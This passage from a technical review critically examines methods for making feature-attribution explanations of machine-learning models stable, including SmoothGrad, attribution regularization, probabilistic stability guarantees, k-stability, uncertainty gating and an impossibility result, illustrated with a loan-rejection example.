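Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a single ReLU unit, SmoothGrad with a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the softened gradient. But softening takes one calculation, while SmoothGrad takes many and its result is random. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, for example, uses 20 noisy copies of the input with a noise level of 0.1. With unlimited copies at that noise level, the explanation for the max function would move by 0.08 over the step. With 20 copies, two runs on the same input differ by 0.18 on average. It would take about 2,000 copies to bring this difference below 0.02, although using the same noise for both inputs would avoid most of the problem.

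This may be why published results for SmoothGrad conflict. It did best on two of Agarwal and colleagues' relative scores, but did much worse than the plain gradient on Xu-Darme and colleagues' local Lipschitz score, which magnifies any difference between runs.

### Training the model to have stable attributions

The faithfulness objection does not apply if the model itself becomes smoother. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, train image classifiers to minimise the average over the training images of

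max over x′ near x of [loss(x′) + β · ‖A(x, x′)‖₁]

The loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is. A(x, x′) is the list of integrated gradients for the loss, with the original image x as the baseline and the perturbed image x′ as the input. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. β sets the weight of the penalty, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training.

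The penalty is meant to catch changes that cancel out. Suppose the loss is max(x₁, x₂) and the input moves from (1.0, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.0). The loss is 1.0 at both points, so adversarial training has nothing to correct. But the attributions are −0.05 for x₁ and +0.05 for x₂, and their absolute values add up to 0.1.

However, the penalty also discourages a strong dependence on any feature, even when that dependence is constant, because it does not directly measure a change in the explanation. If the loss were (x₁ + x₂)/2, its gradient would be (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, but the same move would still give the same attributions and the same penalty of 0.1.

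On flower photographs, training with this objective raised the top-k intersection after a search for damaging perturbations from about 8% for an ordinary model to 66%, and lowered accuracy from about 87% to 82%. Adversarial training alone reached 56% with an accuracy of 84%, so most of the gain did not depend on the attribution penalty. Results for adversarially trained models on ImageNet were less encouraging, as an earlier section describes.

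Retraining also does not help explain decisions that a model has already made. A bank that retrains its model can explain the new model's decisions more consistently, but an applicant the old model rejected still needs an explanation of that model's decision.

### Guarantees about the prediction

Another response is to keep the explanation and test whether the features it lists are enough to determine the prediction. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep only the most important features of an input, blank out the rest and record the model's prediction. They then restore some of the blanked features and check whether the prediction changes. In one example, the patches that LIME selected from a photograph were enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but when three more patches were restored, the model predicted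 "coral reef".

An explanation is hard-stable with radius r if adding any r or fewer features to it leaves the prediction unchanged. Soft stability replaces this yes-or-no condition with the stability rate, the share of those additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose a refusal letter lists income and time in the job, and the model rejects the applicant on those two features alone. Of the two remaining features, adding debt would turn the rejection into an approval, while adding postcode would change nothing. With a radius of 1, there are three cases, including adding nothing. The prediction stays the same in two of them, so the explanation is not hard-stable and its stability rate is 2/3.

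Checking every case soon becomes impossible. Jin and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and kept 49, which leaves 147 to add. There are 10,879 ways to add up to two of them and about 530,000 ways to add up to three. They therefore draw N additions at random and use the share that preserves the prediction as an estimate. The estimate is within ε of the true rate, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

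N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, 150 samples are enough. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738. These sample sizes do not depend on the number of features, and the method works for any model.

Jin and colleagues also give a sample size for certifying hard stability, N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε). If 59 random additions all preserve the prediction, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of all additions would change it. With a radius of 2, this guarantee still allows up to 543 of the 10,879 additions to change the prediction, whereas the definition of hard stability allows none.

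Results at large radii also need careful reading. Every set of added patches is equally likely to be sampled, and most subsets of 147 patches contain about half of them. At a radius of 100, a typical sample therefore adds about 74 patches, and the rate can hardly change beyond a radius of about 90.

Jin and colleagues tested three image classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a language model on tweets. For images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all the methods did better than randomly chosen patches. For tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart. In one photograph, LIME and SHAP highlighted largely the same patches, but SHAP had the higher stability rate at a radius of 2. These two explanations would have been similar by top-k intersection, which does not measure what the model does with the selected features.

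MuS, an earlier method for guaranteeing stability, averages the model's predictions over copies of the input with randomly blanked features. Its guarantees apply only to this averaged model and only up to a radius of 1/(2λ), where λ is the probability of keeping each feature. A λ of 0.25 gives a radius of 2 but makes the model considerably less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that milder averaging, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

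They also prove that averaging multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower limit on the stability rate by λ, so with λ = 0.5 a limit of 0.6 would rise to 0.8. But the proof holds the distance to the decision boundary fixed, and averaging can shrink that distance. For example, if a model adds up one score per feature and predicts "yes" when the total is above zero, averaging multiplies every total by λ, so no prediction changes and the stability rate stays the same. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild averaging than the theorem is.

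An explanation with a high stability rate can still change when the input changes slightly. LIME could select different patches for two nearly identical photographs, and both selections could have a rate of 1. A rate of 1 would help someone who wants sufficient evidence for a prediction, but not an applicant who wants to know why the reasons in the letter changed.

### Publishing only the part that reruns support

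If reruns scramble only the lower part of a ranking, the upper part may still be worth publishing. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* proposes a measure called k-stability for this. It runs the explanation method many times on the same input and estimates how each feature's attribution is distributed over the runs. The distance between two features' distributions p and q is

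d = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher)

The distance between two features is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features is at least a chosen distance apart. The experiments set this threshold at 0.9.

If both attributions are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a distance of 0.9 means their averages are about 2.67σ apart. The lower-ranked feature would then overtake the higher-ranked one in about 3% of runs.

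In the loan example, the attributions were 0.60 for income, 0.20 for time in the job, 0.15 for debt and 0.05 for postcode. Suppose these are averages over many runs and each has a standard deviation of 0.03, so two features must differ by 0.08 to be far enough apart. Income and time in the job differ by 0.40, which is enough, but time in the job and debt differ by only 0.05, so the explanation is 2-stable.

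The definition does not establish that the bank can safely list two reasons, because it compares only features within the top k and never tests whether the second feature is clearly ahead of the third. In this example, debt would replace time in the job as the second feature in about 12% of runs. The definition is also meaningless for k = 1, because a single feature has nothing to be compared with.

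An appendix to the paper gives a better rule for this purpose, which compares every feature in a group with every feature outside it. By that rule, the bank could list income alone or the first three features together, but not the first two. Larger groups can also be easier to separate in practice. For LIME on data about customers who cancel a service, the top six features formed a separable group for about 60% of inputs, and the top four for only about 30%.

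The main experiment compared LIME, SHAP, DiCE and random attributions. DiCE looks for altered inputs that the model would classify differently. Each method ran 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset, with a random forest as the model. The published table counts a tie as a success for both sides. Separating the ties gives these shares of inputs:

| Dataset | SHAP above LIME | Tie | LIME above SHAP | DiCE above random | Tie |
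|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer cancellations | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 34% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 10% | 26% | 36% | 64% |
| Mobile phone prices | 84% | 12% | 4% | 18% | 82% |

SHAP clearly did best, but on the first two datasets it had enough samples to give almost identical results every time. The rankings DiCE supported were usually no longer than those random attributions supported, except on the diabetes data.

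All of this concerns how much an explanation varies when the method is rerun on the same input. The gradient of the max function has the highest possible k-stability, yet it still flips when the input moves by 0.02. The paper also warns that a completely unfaithful method can get the maximum score.

A low k may also mean that the method needs more computing time. In the loan example, averaging three runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.017 and the required gap to 0.046. All four features are then far enough apart for the explanation to be 4-stable. Averaging is worth trying before cutting the list.

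### Withholding explanations where the model is uncertain

A long report might omit a few doubtful explanations. *Uncertainty Gating* describes a way to identify such explanations before computing them. The method estimates how uncertain the model is because of limited training data, for example from the disagreement among the trees of a random forest. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system switches to a more thorough explanation method or gives no explanation.

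The test of the second option used SHAP explanations of a random forest for data on wine, beans and rice. The researchers added noise of varying strength to the inputs and called an explanation stable if its Kendall's tau with the original was at least 0.7. The published precision and recall also reveal how many explanations were stable to begin with:

| Dataset | Stable without withholding | Stable after withholding the most uncertain half | Stable explanations lost |
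|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 65% | 74% | 43% |
| Beans | 81% | nearly 100% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

The filter works well for beans and rice, but withholding half of the rice explanations discards many stable ones, since only 12% were unstable. Withholding 10% of the rice explanations raises the stable share to 94% and loses only 4% of the stable ones. For wine, about one in four of the remaining explanations is unstable even after half are withheld.

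Withholding explanations saves computing time if they are slow to compute. LIME needed 5,000 model evaluations per input, while the uncertainty estimate for a neural network needed only 50. According to the text, average stability rises as the system withholds more explanations, but the paper's table shows the opposite for LIME on the wine data, where average tau fell from 0.747 with every explanation included to 0.725 after withholding half and 0.722 after withholding 70%.

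Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. On photographs of tomato leaves, uncertainty and heatmap stability had a rank correlation of −1, but this was calculated from averages at seven noise levels. More noise raises uncertainty and makes the heatmaps less similar, so these averages would be perfectly correlated even if uncertainty could not identify which individual heatmaps were unstable.

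*Uncertainty Gating* also concludes that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful, because removing the features that SHAP ranked highest changed those predictions less. But a confident prediction has more room to drop. In a linear model, if every feature contributes twice as much for one input as for another, removing the top feature changes the prediction twice as much, even though both explanations are exactly right. Removing random features as well would have shown how much of the difference comes from the explanations.

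Withholding explanations also disadvantages the people concerned. Predictions near a poorly defined decision boundary tend to be uncertain, so an applicant whom the bank only just rejected could be among the most likely to receive no explanation.

### Can a ranking be faithful, stable and complete?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no method can fully solve the problem when features are correlated. They define three properties of a ranking:

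- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it has no ties.

To prove this, suppose a bank trains its model twice with different random seeds. Income has a higher attribution than the debt ratio in the first model and a lower one in the second. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore contradicts the attributions in one of the models.

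"Stable" here refers to retraining, not to small changes in the input. The theorem shows only that the two models cannot share one complete and faithful ranking, and each can still have its own.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, has confirmed that the argument is valid. But the proof assumes that two models rank the features in opposite orders, and it doesn't use correlation. Caraker and colleagues justify this assumption by symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives another model that is just as good.

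Real features are rarely interchangeable, and the paper's experiments show how much this matters. The table gives how often retraining reverses the order of two features (the flip rate, which cannot exceed 50%).

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area of a tumour's cells | 0.98 | 48% |
| Income and debt ratio (synthetic data) | 0.99 | 8% |
| Income and credit score (synthetic data) | 0.98 | 0% |
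| Mean area and mean concave points of the cells | 0.82 | 2% |

The ranking of two correlated features reverses only if they also have similar importance, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. In loan data from Lending Club, they found three correlated pairs but no unstable ones. Reversals also require some randomness in training. When random sampling of rows and columns was turned off, 50 models with different seeds gave identical rankings. The statement in the abstract that ranking a correlated pair "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore true only in a special case.

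The problem is still common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair of features whose order reversed in more than two of 20 retrained models. Datasets with many features were more likely to have such a pair. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection from at least one of 25 models.

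The proposed remedy is to train many models and average their attributions. The executive summary says that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%, but a comparison on synthetic data in the same paper reports 3–4%. For the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models. If the averages came from subsets of those models, only one average of 50 was possible, so the rate had to be zero because there was no second average to compare it with. Under the paper's formula, the flip rate would be about 14% with 50 models, and reaching 5% would take about 120.

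If two features are interchangeable, averaging over more models will not settle their order, because either feature's average is equally likely to be higher. Reporting a tie does help, and Caraker and colleagues recommend it for pairs whose difference is not statistically significant. They suggest telling a rejected applicant that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main factors.

Averaging over models also reduces faithfulness. The result describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but the applicant's rejection came from only one of the models. If that model relied almost entirely on the debt ratio, a letter that names both factors is stable but misleading.

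The same proof works for small input changes if two nearby inputs replace the two models. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) ranks x₁ first at (1.00, 0.99) and x₂ first at (1.00, 1.01), so no ranking can match the gradient at both inputs, stay the same between them and avoid a tie. The softened gradient gives shares of 0.525 and 0.475, which are close to a tie. For an applicant in this position, the most useful explanation may be that the two features were almost equal and that the model used whichever was higher.
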